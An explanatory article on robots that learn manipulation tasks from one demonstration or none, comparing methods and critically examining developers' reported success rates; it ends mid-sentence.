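# Robots that learn from one demonstration or none: what they are being told to do, and how far their behaviour can be predicted

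## What does it mean for a robot to learn a task from one demonstration, or from none?

A robot learns a task in one shot when it performs the task after a single example. It works zero-shot when it attempts a task with no example, usually from a verbal instruction. Few-shot learning uses a handful of examples. All three aim to reduce the labour of teaching. For most of the history of industrial robots, an engineer programmed each motion. The learning robots that followed usually needed an operator to steer them through the same task repeatedly by remote control (teleoperation). Since August 2026, several groups, most of them companies, have published systems that take one recording and start on the task within seconds or minutes.

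### The basic terms

Suppose someone wants a robot arm in their kitchen to put a mug on a shelf. The arm has joints, a gripper and a few cameras, which together make up its embodiment. The owner steers the gripper to the mug, closes the gripper, lifts the mug and sets it on the shelf. The recording of the camera images and the arm's movements is a demonstration. A video of the owner shelving the mug by hand is also a demonstration, although it contains no motor commands and shows a hand instead of a gripper.

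A policy is the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In current systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. For every moment in every recording, the training program feeds the network what the demonstrator observed and adjusts the weights until the output is close to what the demonstrator did next. Formally, it looks for weights θ that make π_θ(a_t | o_t) as high as possible across all the recordings, where π_θ(a_t | o_t) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action a_t given the observation o_t at time t. The formula does not include the purpose of the movement. One attempt by the trained policy is called a rollout.

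A policy trained on fifty recordings from one kitchen tends to work in situations like those in the recordings. If the owner raises the shelf or dims the lights, the policy receives images unlike any in its training. This difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. The robot can also cause one itself. If its arm drifts two centimetres off the demonstrated path, it gets a view of the mug that is in none of the recordings.

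Developers try to cover more of these situations in advance through pretraining, the large-scale training a model receives before anyone teaches it a particular task. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting models as a reusable basis that developers adapt to many tasks. Ordinary web text and images contain no robot actions, so developers have to gather other data. For GR00T 2, a model of November 2026, NVIDIA used 402,730 hours of video from head cameras worn by people at work, 10,184 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

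The owner of the mug can give a pretrained policy a demonstration in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the policy further on data from the task, which changes its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed and gives the policy the demonstration as an extra input, much as one pastes an example into a chatbot's prompt. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both with one expression, π_θ(A_t | h_t, C_t), in which the next block of movements A_t depends on the weights θ, the history h_t of the current attempt, and the context C_t. Fine-tuning replaces θ, while in-context learning adds the demonstration to C_t, so the policy returns to its earlier behaviour when the demonstration is removed.

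"One-shot" therefore specifies the number of examples but not where the information from them is stored, as Huang and colleagues point out. The time required varies considerably. NVIDIA needed about 30 minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics card to adapt GR00T 2 to a task from five demonstrations. HOST, a system from a group affiliated with the company X Square Robot, keeps its weights fixed and took an average of 29 seconds to take in a video of a person. Both figures come from the developers.

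A specification is all the information a robot is given about what people want it to do, including demonstrations, instructions, corrections and rules. The instruction "Put the mug on the shelf" leaves out which end of the shelf to use and which way the handle should point. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that people should prompt robots with video because a recording shows details like these that a sentence omits. A recording also shows details that the robot's owner never cared about, so one demonstration can be ambiguous, meaning that it fits several different intended tasks.

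### Four kinds of novelty

A zero-shot result means little until somebody names what the robot had not met before. There are four main candidates.

| What is new | With the mug | What the system has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The object | A mug with an unfamiliar shape | Where to grasp it and how wide to open the gripper |
| The place | The same mug in another kitchen | Finding mug and shelf against a new background, at new heights and distances |
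| The task | Hanging the mug on a hook, after training on shelves only | Which steps to take, and what counts as finished |
| The robot | A different arm with a different gripper | Which joint movements produce the same effect |

Writers easily switch between these senses. In a single sentence on related work, *Any2Act* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies "zero-shot" to one model that attempts unseen tasks and to another that carries tasks over to new robot bodies. Engineers also speak of zero-shot transfer from simulation to reality, in which a policy practises a task in a simulator and then runs in the real world without any real recordings of that task. This is a special case of the new place.

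Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with another, because each depends on a different kind of variety in the training data. A policy trained on ten thousand mugs in one kitchen may grasp new mugs but fail to locate a shelf in an unfamiliar room. Recordings from one type of arm contain almost no information about how another type moves, however many tasks they cover.

How well GR00T N1.5, an earlier NVIDIA model, handles new tasks without demonstrations depends on what counts as "zero-shot". In NVIDIA's own tests, the model succeeded 15% of the time on objects new to it, against 0% for its predecessor. The rate rose to 55% after further training on human videos that included those objects, so they were no longer new to the model. NVIDIA also taught the model eight new behaviours, using 50 synthetic recordings of each. It wrote that these behaviours could be considered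 zero-shot in the sense that nobody had teleoperated the robot through them, but acknowledged that it had trained the model on them explicitly. It left full generalisation to new behaviours and new environments for future work.

In the case of GR00T 2, the robot was new to the model, but the procedures had appeared in its training videos. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), reports that NVIDIA trained the model on laboratory procedures filmed from cameras on a person's head and wrists, then ran it on a robot with two mechanical hands. The robot succeeded at all four procedures without a teleoperated demonstration of any of them.

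On new tasks, HOST succeeded 17% of the time with no demonstration and 62% of the time with one video of a human demonstration. The group ran these tests on its own robots and tasks, as iXBT noted in *Робота научили новому навыку по одному видео с человеком* (2026), and did not try other groups' robots, unfamiliar rooms or other types of object. The 62% therefore gives little indication of how well HOST would work in someone's own kitchen.

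Some researchers have begun to grade how much a test differs from the demonstration. *JEPA-ICL* (2026), a paper on robots that follow demonstrations, tests each task at four levels, from the same scene as the demonstration up to objects that serve the same purpose but have to be handled differently. For tasks outside its pretraining data, it first fine-tunes the policy on ten robot demonstrations and calls this "adaptation with limited data, not zero-shot transfer", a distinction few announcements make.

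### New to the user, or new to the training data

A task can also be new relative to the pretraining data, and this matters more for prediction. The owner shows the robot once how to shelve the mug, and it works. If the pretraining data contained thousands of people shelving mugs, the demonstration may only have picked out an existing routine, even though the owner sees the robot as having learned something. Huang and colleagues distinguish between new evidence that specifies a command, identifies a familiar routine, combines relations the model already knows, or teaches an unfamiliar rule. A successful rollout can look the same in every case. The difference appears when the owner asks for something that no one in the training data did, such as storing mugs on their sides.

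To tell these cases apart, someone has to search the training data. Generalist AI did this for its model GEN-1.5. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of a brush sweeping a block into a bowl, the model used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a search of 1,891,392 scenes by verbal description, in which the nearest examples bore little resemblance to this behaviour. It qualifies its claim of novelty with "to the best of our knowledge". That caution is justified, because a search that relies on descriptions could easily miss a few seconds of dustpan use in a scene labelled "cleaning the kitchen". Outsiders cannot repeat the search without the recordings.

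NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of the human video used to train GR00T 2, about a quarter of the total. Searching this portion could prove that a task was in the training data, but not that it was absent, because roughly 300,000 hours would remain unsearched.

NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks and reported average success of 40% with no demonstration of the task on the robot, 71% with one and 95% with five. Infobae describes these as tasks that the robot had not practised, which does not rule out their appearing in the 400,000 hours of people at work. Citing TechRepublic, it adds that NVIDIA chose them from tasks on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on a task picked at random from somebody's house. Outside groups need the model's weights to repeat the test, and NVIDIA promised those for December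 2026.

### From guided arms to prompts

Teaching robots by example is much older than the networks now used for it. Generalist AI traces the idea at least to the teaching by guiding in the 1954 Unimate patent and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Copy Demo of 1970. In teaching by guiding, a person moves the arm through the task once, and the machine stores the positions and replays them. This works as long as the objects are exactly where they were before. In the Copy Demo, a camera viewed a finished structure of toy blocks, and the arm built a copy from spare blocks, using vision and planning software that programmers had written by hand.

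The modern form dates from *One-shot imitation learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which trained a network on pairs of demonstrations. The two demonstrations in each pair showed the same task, such as stacking all the blocks into one tower, but the blocks started in different positions. The network received the whole first demonstration and the current state of the second, and was trained to output the actions that would reproduce the second. Replaying the first would fail because the blocks were elsewhere, so the network had to use what the two demonstrations had in common. After training, the researchers gave it one demonstration of a task outside the training set.

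Their blocks were simulated, but before the end of the year researchers at OpenAI and UC Berkeley had one-shot imitation running on physical arms. One of the early methods, visual meta-imitation, used the single demonstration to update the weights, so the field has been split between fine-tuning and in-context learning almost from the start.

Huang and colleagues point out that this generation of networks is limited to the distinctions available in its training tasks, so a network trained on block towers learns to tell block towers apart. Duan and colleagues expected that a far greater variety of tasks would lead to a general system, and much of the later work in effect tests that expectation. At first, developers used pretrained language and vision models only for perception, while hand-built software still determined the robot's motion. Psiris and colleagues date this phase to 2018–2021.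 The next step was vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements directly. World action models, such as GR00T 2, predict future video together with the actions that would produce it.

GEN-1.5, HOST and Skild AI's S1 all appeared in August 2026. With each, the user supplies a demonstration as a prompt, and the weights stay fixed. Any2Act, pretrained on 10,000 tasks, followed in November, the same month that NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026), also from November, instead takes a general model that predicts outputs from labelled examples in a table and uses it to predict robot movements directly from the demonstration.

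### Where the rest of the behaviour comes from

In teaching by guiding, the person at the arm supplied the entire movement. According to Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva*, GEN-1.5 works from a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, after pretraining that the company puts at more than half a million hours. Twelve seconds is roughly one part in 150 million of that. The demonstration still matters a great deal, since HOST went from 17% to 62% with the same weights and one added video, by its developers' figures. But a few seconds of video rarely cover how hard to grip, what to do about a plate in the way, or when to give up, so these usually have to come from somewhere else.

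Generalist AI compares this kind of teaching to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The model can then do more than the user intended. Some of the company's models were fine-tuned only to put a single block into a single bowl, but they also sorted blocks by colour or category. Huang and colleagues say more generally that broader pretraining gives a model more behaviours to draw on when it is shown a new example, but also strengthens familiar behaviour that may conflict with that example.

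The less evidence a robot receives about a task, the more its behaviour depends on earlier training that the user did not choose and cannot see. One demonstration at least shows the robot which shelf the owner's mug goes on. If the owner only gives a spoken instruction, the robot's choice of shelf may depend on where other people kept their mugs in its training data.

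## How does a robot turn one demonstration into movement in a new scene?

Replaying a recorded movement fails if the object, such as a mug, has moved, so the robot has to keep some features of the demonstration and adapt others to the new scene. There are four main ways to do this. Meta-learning trains a network in advance so that it can learn a new task from one small weight update. Conditioning, a form of in-context learning, gives the network the demonstration as an input. Geometric transfer defines the recorded path relative to the object, so that the path moves with it. Some developers have recently returned to ordinary fine-tuning, using models pretrained so extensively that ten updates are enough.

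### Meta-learning

The visual meta-imitation of 2017 came from Finn, Yu and colleagues, who described it in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*. It needs a large set of training tasks with at least two demonstrations of each, d₁ and d₂, in which the objects start in different places. The training program begins with the current weights θ and takes one step of behaviour cloning on d₁:

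θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; d₁)

Here L is the error in predicting the demonstrator's actions, the gradient ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. This is the inner update. The program then checks how well the new weights θ′ predict the actions in d₂, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that second error, summed over the training tasks:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′; d₂)

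This outer update, which has its own step size β, improves the weights from which the inner update starts. If the inner update only memorised where the mug stood in d₁, the predictions for d₂ would be poor, and the outer update would adjust the starting weights to discourage such memorising. After many rounds, one step on a single demonstration produces behaviour that also works for other positions. When a user later teaches the robot a task, the robot performs only the inner update.

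Training a large network this way takes a lot of computation because θ′ depends on θ, so the gradient in the outer update contains second derivatives of the error. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) add in *POIL* that methods of this kind generalise only within the range of their training data, and that recordings with robot actions cost far more to collect than images or text.

### Conditioning on the demonstration

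A conditioned policy, π_θ(a_t | o_t, h_t, D), uses the demonstration D, the current observation o_t and the history h_t to choose the action a_t. Developers train it on pairs of recordings of the same task, as Duan and colleagues did with simulated blocks.

Suitable pairs used to be scarce, especially pairs of a human video and a robot recording. Ren and colleagues, nearly all affiliated with the robot maker Galbot, found an easy source of pairs for their system Any2Act in robot training data. Operators usually record each task many times, so any two recordings of the same task can form a pair. The group pretrained Any2Act on 1.2 million recordings, about 10,000 hours, from Galbot's own two-armed robots. The researchers used a pair only if the grippers opened and closed in the same order in both recordings. Otherwise the policy would have had to match a recording made with the left arm to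 one made with the right.

The complete policy is

(a_{t:t+H}, o_{t+h}) ~ π(· | o_t, q_{≤t}, ℓ, W(T_k(D), o_{≤t}))

The outputs on the left are the next two seconds of movement and a prediction of what the cameras will show two seconds ahead. On the right, q_{≤t} is the record of the robot's joint positions and ℓ is a verbal instruction. T_k translates a demonstration from source k (a person, a simulator, another robot) into the robot's own format. W selects the few seconds of the demonstration that matter at the moment. The robot carries out the first second of the predicted movement, then makes a new prediction.

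The robot in Any2Act, by Ren and colleagues, has a camera in its head and one on each wrist, and it moves by setting joint angles. A video of a person contains neither wrist views nor joint angles, so the software rebuilds the scene in a simulator, lists what the person did to each object, and has a simulated copy of the robot produce the same effects. In their example, someone picks up a screwdriver by the handle, puts it into a case and closes the lid. The simulated robot must also hold the screwdriver by the handle, leave it in the same position in the case and close the lid. The software computes a new grasp, a new path over the wall of the case and a new arm posture, because a two-finger gripper cannot follow the path of a hand. A human reviewer still checks the list against the video, which takes an average of 3.5 minutes per video.

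A translated demonstration has the right format, but simulated images have rendering faults and recordings from other robots show the wrong arms. For each type of source, the group uses 200 pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights (about 2% of the model) that acts only on the demonstration. Across twelve tasks, Any2Act's success rate averaged 65.1% with recordings from its own robot, 57.9% with human videos, and 51.0% and 48.2% with recordings from two other makes of robot. Without the adapters, the rate with the other robots' recordings was about 1.5%. The group also had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, plan each task and carry it out in the simulator. These demonstrations, which no person had performed, led to 59.1% success.

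**Tracking progress.** The policy reads a window that runs from one second before the current point in the demonstration to three seconds after it. Finding that point is difficult because the robot and the demonstrator work at different speeds. A separate program, the tracker, compares the current camera images with images taken from the demonstration at one-second intervals. The mismatch between the present time t and moment s of the demonstration is a cost c_t(s). A single comparison can mislead, since a gripper over a shelf looks much the same just before and just after it lets go, so the tracker adds up costs over time:

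F_t(s) = c_t(s) + min [F_{t−1}(s−δ) + λ(δ)], with δ from 0 to 4

F_t(s) is the lowest total penalty of any history of progress through the demonstration that ends at moment s. The number δ is how many moments the robot has advanced since the last check, and λ(δ) is a small penalty of 0.01 for standing still, 0 for advancing by one moment, and 0.03 for each moment skipped. The moment with the lowest total becomes the current point.

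Suppose moment 10 shows the gripper closed around the mug and moment 11 shows the mug in the air. At the last check the totals were 1.00 for moment 10, 1.20 for moment 11, and higher everywhere else. The new images fit moment 11 better, with a mismatch of 0.10, against 0.30 for moment 10. Staying at moment 10 gives 1.00 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 1.31, and advancing to moment 11 gives 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10, so the tracker moves to moment 11 and the window moves with it.

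**Going back after a failure.** Since δ is never negative, this recursion cannot move backwards. But if the mug slips and lands on the table again, the scene resembles an earlier part of the demonstration. A second test therefore searches up to 15 seconds back for a moment that fits the current images clearly better than both the present one and any other candidate. If it finds one, the tracker restarts there. The policy then uses the earlier part of the demonstration to grasp the mug wherever it now is, rather than replaying its earlier actions. In one trial, a person pulled a bag out of the gripper and moved it, and the robot picked it up again although it had not been trained on such an interruption.

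When Ren and colleagues switched this rollback off, average success over the twelve tasks fell from 65.1% to 54.1%, and success at moving books from a shelf into a box fell from 84% to 46%. Rollback works only when trying again can undo the failure. A broken mug matches no moment of the demonstration, so the tracker has no suitable point to return to.

The HOST system also uses a moving window, but it learns to estimate its progress instead of computing it with a fixed recursion. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the policy succeeded 21% of the time when it received the whole human video at once, 29% with a window chosen by elapsed time, and 45% with a window chosen by progress. Success rose to 62% when the policy was also trained to predict the state that corresponds to the next stage of the video, instead of its state a fixed time ahead. The policy evidently needs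 to know which part of the video applies at each moment.

HOST also predicts its own future camera images before it computes a movement. Huang and colleagues class systems that use such predictions to control a robot separately from those that go straight from demonstration to action. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a version that mapped the video directly to movements reached 34%, while the full sequence of finding the current stage, predicting the images and deriving the movement from them reached 62%. A plausible reason for the difference is that the predicted images already show the robot's own gripper in its own scene, so the last step doesn't have to translate a human hand's movements into the robot's.

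S1 belongs to the same group. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the company pretrained it on recordings in which only a demonstration specified the task, and that demonstration often came from another scene, viewpoint or body. Skild AI reports that in one evening test, where the robot had to pot a plant, it began recording the human demonstration at 9:16 and the robot started work at 9:27.

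GEN-1.5 holds the prompt and the robot's latest observations in the same 30-second memory. Generalist AI put two separate demonstrations in the prompt, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did one after the other and added the movements in between, which neither demonstration contained. Demonstrations from a simulator also worked for some tasks, although the pretraining data included no simulation.

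### Moving the path with the object

Conditioned policies contain no explicit statement of where the mug is. Whatever they compute about its position stays somewhere inside the network. Geometric transfer makes the position explicit. The software estimates where the object was during the demonstration, expresses the gripper's path relative to it, and applies the same relative path to the object's new position:

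x_new = p_new + R (x_demo − p_demo)

Here p_demo and p_new are the object's old and new positions, R is the rotation between its old and new orientations, and x is a point on the gripper's path.

For example, the mug might be at (0.40, 0.10) on a table during the demonstration, measured in metres, with its handle pointing along the first axis. The gripper closes on the handle at (0.45, 0.10), so the grasp point relative to the mug is (0.05, 0). The next day the mug is at (0.30, −0.20) and has turned 90° anticlockwise. The rotation changes the relative grasp point to (0, 0.05), and adding this to the mug's new position gives a new grasp point of (0.30, −0.15). A robot that repeated the original coordinates would close its gripper 29 cm from that point.

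The calculation is exact, so the accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of the object's pose (its position and orientation). If the estimated angle is wrong by 5°, a grasp point 5 cm from the object's centre moves by about 4 mm, which a gripper may well tolerate. A point 20 cm from the centre moves by about 1.7 cm (2 × 20 × sin 2.5°), which is probably enough to make the robot miss when hanging a long-handled pan on a hook.

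The formula also assumes that everything relevant moves with the object. For the mug, this holds only until the gripper has lifted it. After that, the path must follow the shelf, which has not turned by 90°. A person or a program must therefore decide which object each part of the path should follow.

The largest test of this approach is *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025), which divides a task into two phases. In the alignment phase, the robot moves its gripper into the right position relative to the object, and in the interaction phase it manipulates the object. The study compared several designs for each phase with the usual alternative, a single policy trained by behaviour cloning to do the whole task, in 3,450 rollouts on real robots. The two-phase approach needed far less data, and behaviour cloning performed consistently worse in both phases.

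The group used these results to build Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), which stores demonstrations and retrieves a suitable one for each task. Dreczkowski and colleagues used it to teach a robot 1,000 everyday tasks in under 24 hours of demonstrator time, or less than a minute and a half per task. They report that it also works with new objects of a familiar kind. The group ran another 2,200 rollouts to explore where MT3 works and where it fails. Spread evenly over the thousand tasks, these would give only about two attempts per task, which is enough to compare families of tasks but not to establish that any particular task works reliably. The study has since appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*, according to RoboPapers' *Ep#94*, an interview with three of the four researchers. It is one of the few large results in this field that did not come from a company selling the system.

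When a robot replays a path, nudging the object mid-task spoils the attempt, however accurate the initial pose estimate. Kim and colleagues note that two earlier alignment methods, both co-authored by Edward Johns of the thousand-task study, correct the robot's course only until it reaches the starting position. The robot then replays the movement without looking. Both methods also require the new object to belong to the same category as the one in the demonstration.

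POIL, Kim and colleagues' own system, addresses these problems by tracking ten points on the part of the object that does the work. For a mug that has to hang on a rack, this is the handle. A vision and language model finds the handle by name, and the software matches the ten points to the handle of another mug, a teapot or a handbag. During the movement, cameras follow the points. The controller first finds the moment τ* of the transferred path at which the points would lie closest to where they are now. It then gives each point i a desired velocity:

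v_i = ẋ_i*(τ*) + η (x_i*(τ*) − x_i)

The first term is the velocity on the transferred path at that moment, and the second pulls the point back towards the path, more strongly for larger η. The points on a rigid object cannot move independently, so the controller computes the single combination of shift and rotation that best fits all ten velocities. Because the controller guides the handle rather than the gripper, the robot can hold the mug differently from the demonstrator and can recover if someone twists the mug in its grip.

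Kim and colleagues prove that, in the final phase, this controller brings a rigid object to the target orientation from almost any starting orientation. In a simulation that supplied perfect point positions and moved the object directly, it succeeded in all 100 trials of each of four tasks, even from starting positions far from the demonstrated one. The complete system did less well, succeeding in 39 of 50 trials with a simulated mug lying on its side. In seven of the failures the software did not find the handle correctly (once mistaking the rack for it), in three there was no usable grasp, and in one the mug hit the floor. On a real arm, with an operator placing the mug in the gripper, the system succeeded in six of ten trials. Three failures came from losing track of the points and one from a path the arm could not follow. The proof is still valuable, but hardly any of the failures came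 from the part of the system it covers.

### A few gradient steps

GEN-1.5 can also learn by changing its weights. It uses the inner update of meta-learning, θ ← θ − α ∇L, without any outer training to prepare for it. Generalist AI applied ten updates, with five minutes of data for each task, and raised average success over ten tasks from 59% to 83%. In another test, a single update on one minute of data produced 66.5% success on a held-out task. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of update steps.

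The 83% result used five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, so it is no longer one-shot. That is at least 25 times as much recorded material as the single prompt of 3 to 12 seconds. The 83% and 59% results therefore differ in both the amount of evidence and the mechanism. Generalist AI also compared the two mechanisms on the same demonstration data, and in some cases a demonstration in the prompt worked better than one to five gradient steps.

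Ten steps of fine-tuning changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. The company takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges what the model already contains. If that is right, the method should fail for skills that pretraining did not cover, even if all 50 demonstrations are good.

Changing weights can damage other skills. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of a new task, then retested them on seven tasks they had already mastered. The best of the three kept 43% of its earlier success and the worst kept 20%. HOST, whose weights stay fixed, lost almost nothing. Ten steps change the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does, but we would have to run the same test before and after to know whether the robot's older skills survived.

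### What the success rates measure

The main results look similar at first sight.

| System | What it received for the new task | Test | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration as a prompt | Ten short tasks | 59% of attempts | Generalist AI |
| GEN-1.5 | About 50 demonstrations, ten gradient steps | Ten short tasks | 83% of attempts | Generalist AI |
| S1 | One video as a prompt | Unseen tasks, with people stepping in after failures | 66% of steps | Skild AI |
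| Any2Act | One demonstration as a prompt | Six new tasks, 100 attempts each | 57.5% of attempts | Ren and colleagues |
| HOST | One human video as a prompt | Part of a set of 50 new tasks, 20 attempts each | 62% of attempts | Chen and colleagues |

Every figure comes from the group that built the system, which used its own robot and chose the tasks. GEN-1.5's results had a standard deviation of ten percentage points around their average, and its tasks were short, such as opening a jar or a zip.

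S1's 66% needs the most careful reading because it measures success on individual steps, not completed tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the problem and let it continue, so that Skild AI could grade every step. If a task had twelve independent steps, each with a 66% chance of success, the robot would complete all twelve without help about 0.7% of the time (0.66¹²). Real steps are not independent, and Skild AI reports that S1 often tries again after a mistake, so the true rate for complete tasks could be far higher. It could also be lower, because each correction gave the robot a better start on the next step than it would have had alone. The company's videos of ten-minute tasks, such as cooking a pancake or making pour-over coffee, show that S1 can finish them, but not how often it does.

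Skild AI trained two versions of the policy on the same data with the same computing power, one prompted with a video and the other with a verbal instruction. After 100,000 hours of training data, the video version completed 66% of the steps in unseen tasks and the language version 9%. With only 1,000 hours, and on tasks that were in the training data, the language version completed 53% and the video version 43%. According to Skild AI, a video contains so much detail that a policy with little training responds to the wrong parts of it. A short instruction makes that mistake less likely, and may be enough for a familiar task.

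Skild AI also calculated that the language version needed fine-tuning on roughly 380 recordings of the new task to match the single video. With 2,000 recordings it reached 86%, well above what the video achieved. For a task that a factory repeats all year, collecting the 2,000 recordings may be the better choice.

Any2Act's 57.5% success rate is for complete tasks, done within a time limit and without human correction. Each task had five demonstrations and five test scenes that differed from those in the demonstrations. Success ranged from 38% for putting away napkins and fruit, which requires an unusual grasp, to 77% for gathering fruit and vegetables into a basket. Two vision-language-action models, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task, averaged 43.0% and 47.5%.

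These six tasks mostly recombine skills from the pretraining data. Another six required new skills, such as handling a cloth bag or pouring with two arms. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Any2Act on 20 demonstrations of each of these tasks, after which it reached 72.7%. They explain that one demonstration can specify what to do but cannot supply a skill the robot lacks.

Their experiments also show how much the demonstration and the pretraining depend on each other. On the six recombined tasks, a version pretrained on 400 hours and given a demonstration succeeded 13.3% of the time. A version pretrained on the full 10,000 hours but given only a verbal instruction succeeded 13.7% of the time. With both the demonstration and the 10,000 hours, the success rate was 57.5%.

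Ren and colleagues also provide a partial outside check on HOST. They retrained it on their own data, ran it on their own robot, and measured 15.7% on the same six tasks. HOST's developers report 62%. Ren and colleagues conclude that Any2Act makes better use of a demonstration, but the gap may also reflect the different tasks, the different robot, or the limited effort that groups put into tuning a competitor's system. A buyer could not have predicted the 15.7% from the published 62%.

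### Does the ability have to be trained for?

Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 to follow demonstrations. The training data consisted of continuous recordings of activity in homes, warehouses and factories, and nobody paired one recording with another as a demonstration to copy. When a demonstration from another time and place is used as a prompt, the model encounters a sudden jump between scenes that never occurred in training. The company found that prompting worked anyway, and says the ability emerged from large-scale pretraining. It compares this to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

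Skild AI takes the opposite approach and, like Paxton, argues that a robot has to be trained to use a demonstration. They reason that a policy learns only what it needs to reduce its training error. If the training data always shows shelving when a mug and a shelf are in view, the policy can predict the right action from the scene without using the demonstration. It will use the demonstration only if the same scene could lead to several tasks and nothing else tells them apart. Skild AI therefore trains on a great variety of tasks in which only the demonstration shows what to do. For the same reason, Ren and colleagues take the milder step of deleting the verbal instruction from a fifth of the training samples.

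HOST offers some support for deliberate training. It performed poorly when trained with only the smaller set of human-robot pairs, without the stage that pairs robot recordings with each other, and it improved steadily as Chen and colleagues added more pairs of robot recordings. However, this shows only that HOST needs such pairs at its own scale of 193,462 recordings of 229 tasks. Half a million hours of ordinary recordings might have worked as well.

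The two positions may be closer than they look, because Generalist AI itself suggests that physical work is full of repetition. When a worker packs one box after another, the first few seconds of a recording in effect demonstrate how to pack the next box, which is in a slightly different place. A model that learns to predict such recordings is training on pairs of demonstration and repetition, although nobody made them on purpose. If so, the open question is whether developers gain anything by constructing pairs deliberately, and for which tasks.

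Skild AI believes that models gain a great deal from special training. It argues that GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT, a system that Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues published in 2026, work mostly on tasks that are short or already familiar from training. Skild AI is right that length is a limit, since a ten-minute demonstration would not fit into GEN-1.5's 30-second memory, but that is not evidence about whether the ability can emerge without special training. Skild AI's comparison of video with language does not settle the question either, because it trained each version specifically for the kind of prompt it received. A direct test would train two models on identical recordings, one with constructed pairs and one without, and then prompt both with the same new demonstrations.

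The answer affects how well developers can predict their own systems. Ren and colleagues know which pairs Any2Act learned from, so they can search them for tasks that resemble a new one. Generalist AI writes that the cause of GEN-1.5's ability is "difficult to pinpoint". Until that cause is known, developers can only find out whether a particular demonstration will work by trying it on the robot.

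## How does a robot attempt a task it has never been shown?

Without a demonstration, a robot has only the instruction, its current sensor readings and what it learned in training. Developers have three main ways to turn the instruction into movement. A vision-language-action model computes the movement directly from the words and the camera images. A planner divides the task into steps that the robot can already perform. A world action model predicts both how the scene should change and the movements that would produce that change.

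A robot that succeeds at a new task may have recombined skills it already had or produced a new movement. Suppose a robot's training recordings show it putting mugs on shelves and plates in a sink. If its owner asks it to put a mug in the sink, it can grasp as it did with the mugs and place as it did with the plates. If the owner asks it to unscrew the lid of a travel mug, and no robot recording contains a twisting motion, it has to produce a new movement. The boundary is gradual, because even a slightly higher shelf requires a path that nobody recorded. Still, a robot that recombines well may be unable to twist a lid, since its recordings don't show how.

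### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, a network that developers train on images and text from the web to answer questions about pictures. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and the instruction into short pieces of text, then turns each patch and piece into a token, which is a list of numbers. The network updates each token with information from the others, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. This can link the token for "mug" to the patches that show the mug. The last part of the network uses the updated tokens to compute a movement.

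Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, describe two forms of output. Early models treated movement as a kind of text. Developers divided the range of each motion into numbered bins, and the network predicted one number after another:

p(A | o, ℓ) = ∏ p(a_k | a_1, …, a_{k−1}, o, ℓ)

Here A is the sequence of numbers, a_k is its kth number, o is the camera images and joint positions, and ℓ is the instruction. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm in either direction per step and that range is divided into 256 bins, each bin covers about 0.4 mm.

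Most recent models, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, generate a whole block of continuous movements at once. They begin with random numbers and correct them in several small steps:

A_{s+δ} = A_s + δ · v_θ(A_s, s, o, ℓ)

The index s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), δ is the size of a step, and v_θ is the correction the network has learned to make. Because every correction depends on o and ℓ, the same random numbers can turn into a grasp at the mug or the plate, depending on the instruction.

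The model learns from web data what mugs, vegetables and celebrities look like and what people call them. It learns movement only from robot recordings, since web text and images contain no robot actions. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) conclude in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that vision-language-action models cope well with new meanings but struggle with unfamiliar physical motions. In the paper's opening example, as summarised by the research group OpenMOSS, such a model can move a Coke can to Taylor Swift because it can recognise her, but it will often be unable to untie a shoelace if the robot data never included that. Moving the can is recombination, because the movement comes from the robot data and only the destination comes from the web.

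Policies often fail even when a task only recombines familiar elements. Zhang and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University, who did not build the models they tested, took ten simulated tasks that the policies had been trained on and changed the object to be moved, its destination or the surrounding scene, one at a time. Some of the replacement objects were new to the policies. π0.5 succeeded 94.0% of the time on the original tasks and 39.0% over 800 attempts at the changed ones. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 fell from 94.6% to 13.0%, and failed all 200 attempts in which only the scene had changed. π0.5 did better with an unfamiliar object (49.5%) than with a different familiar one (25.0%), so the object's unfamiliarity was not the main difficulty. A policy can also repeat what it did in a similar scene regardless of the instruction.

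To locate the failure, Zhang and colleagues split the probability of success into two factors:

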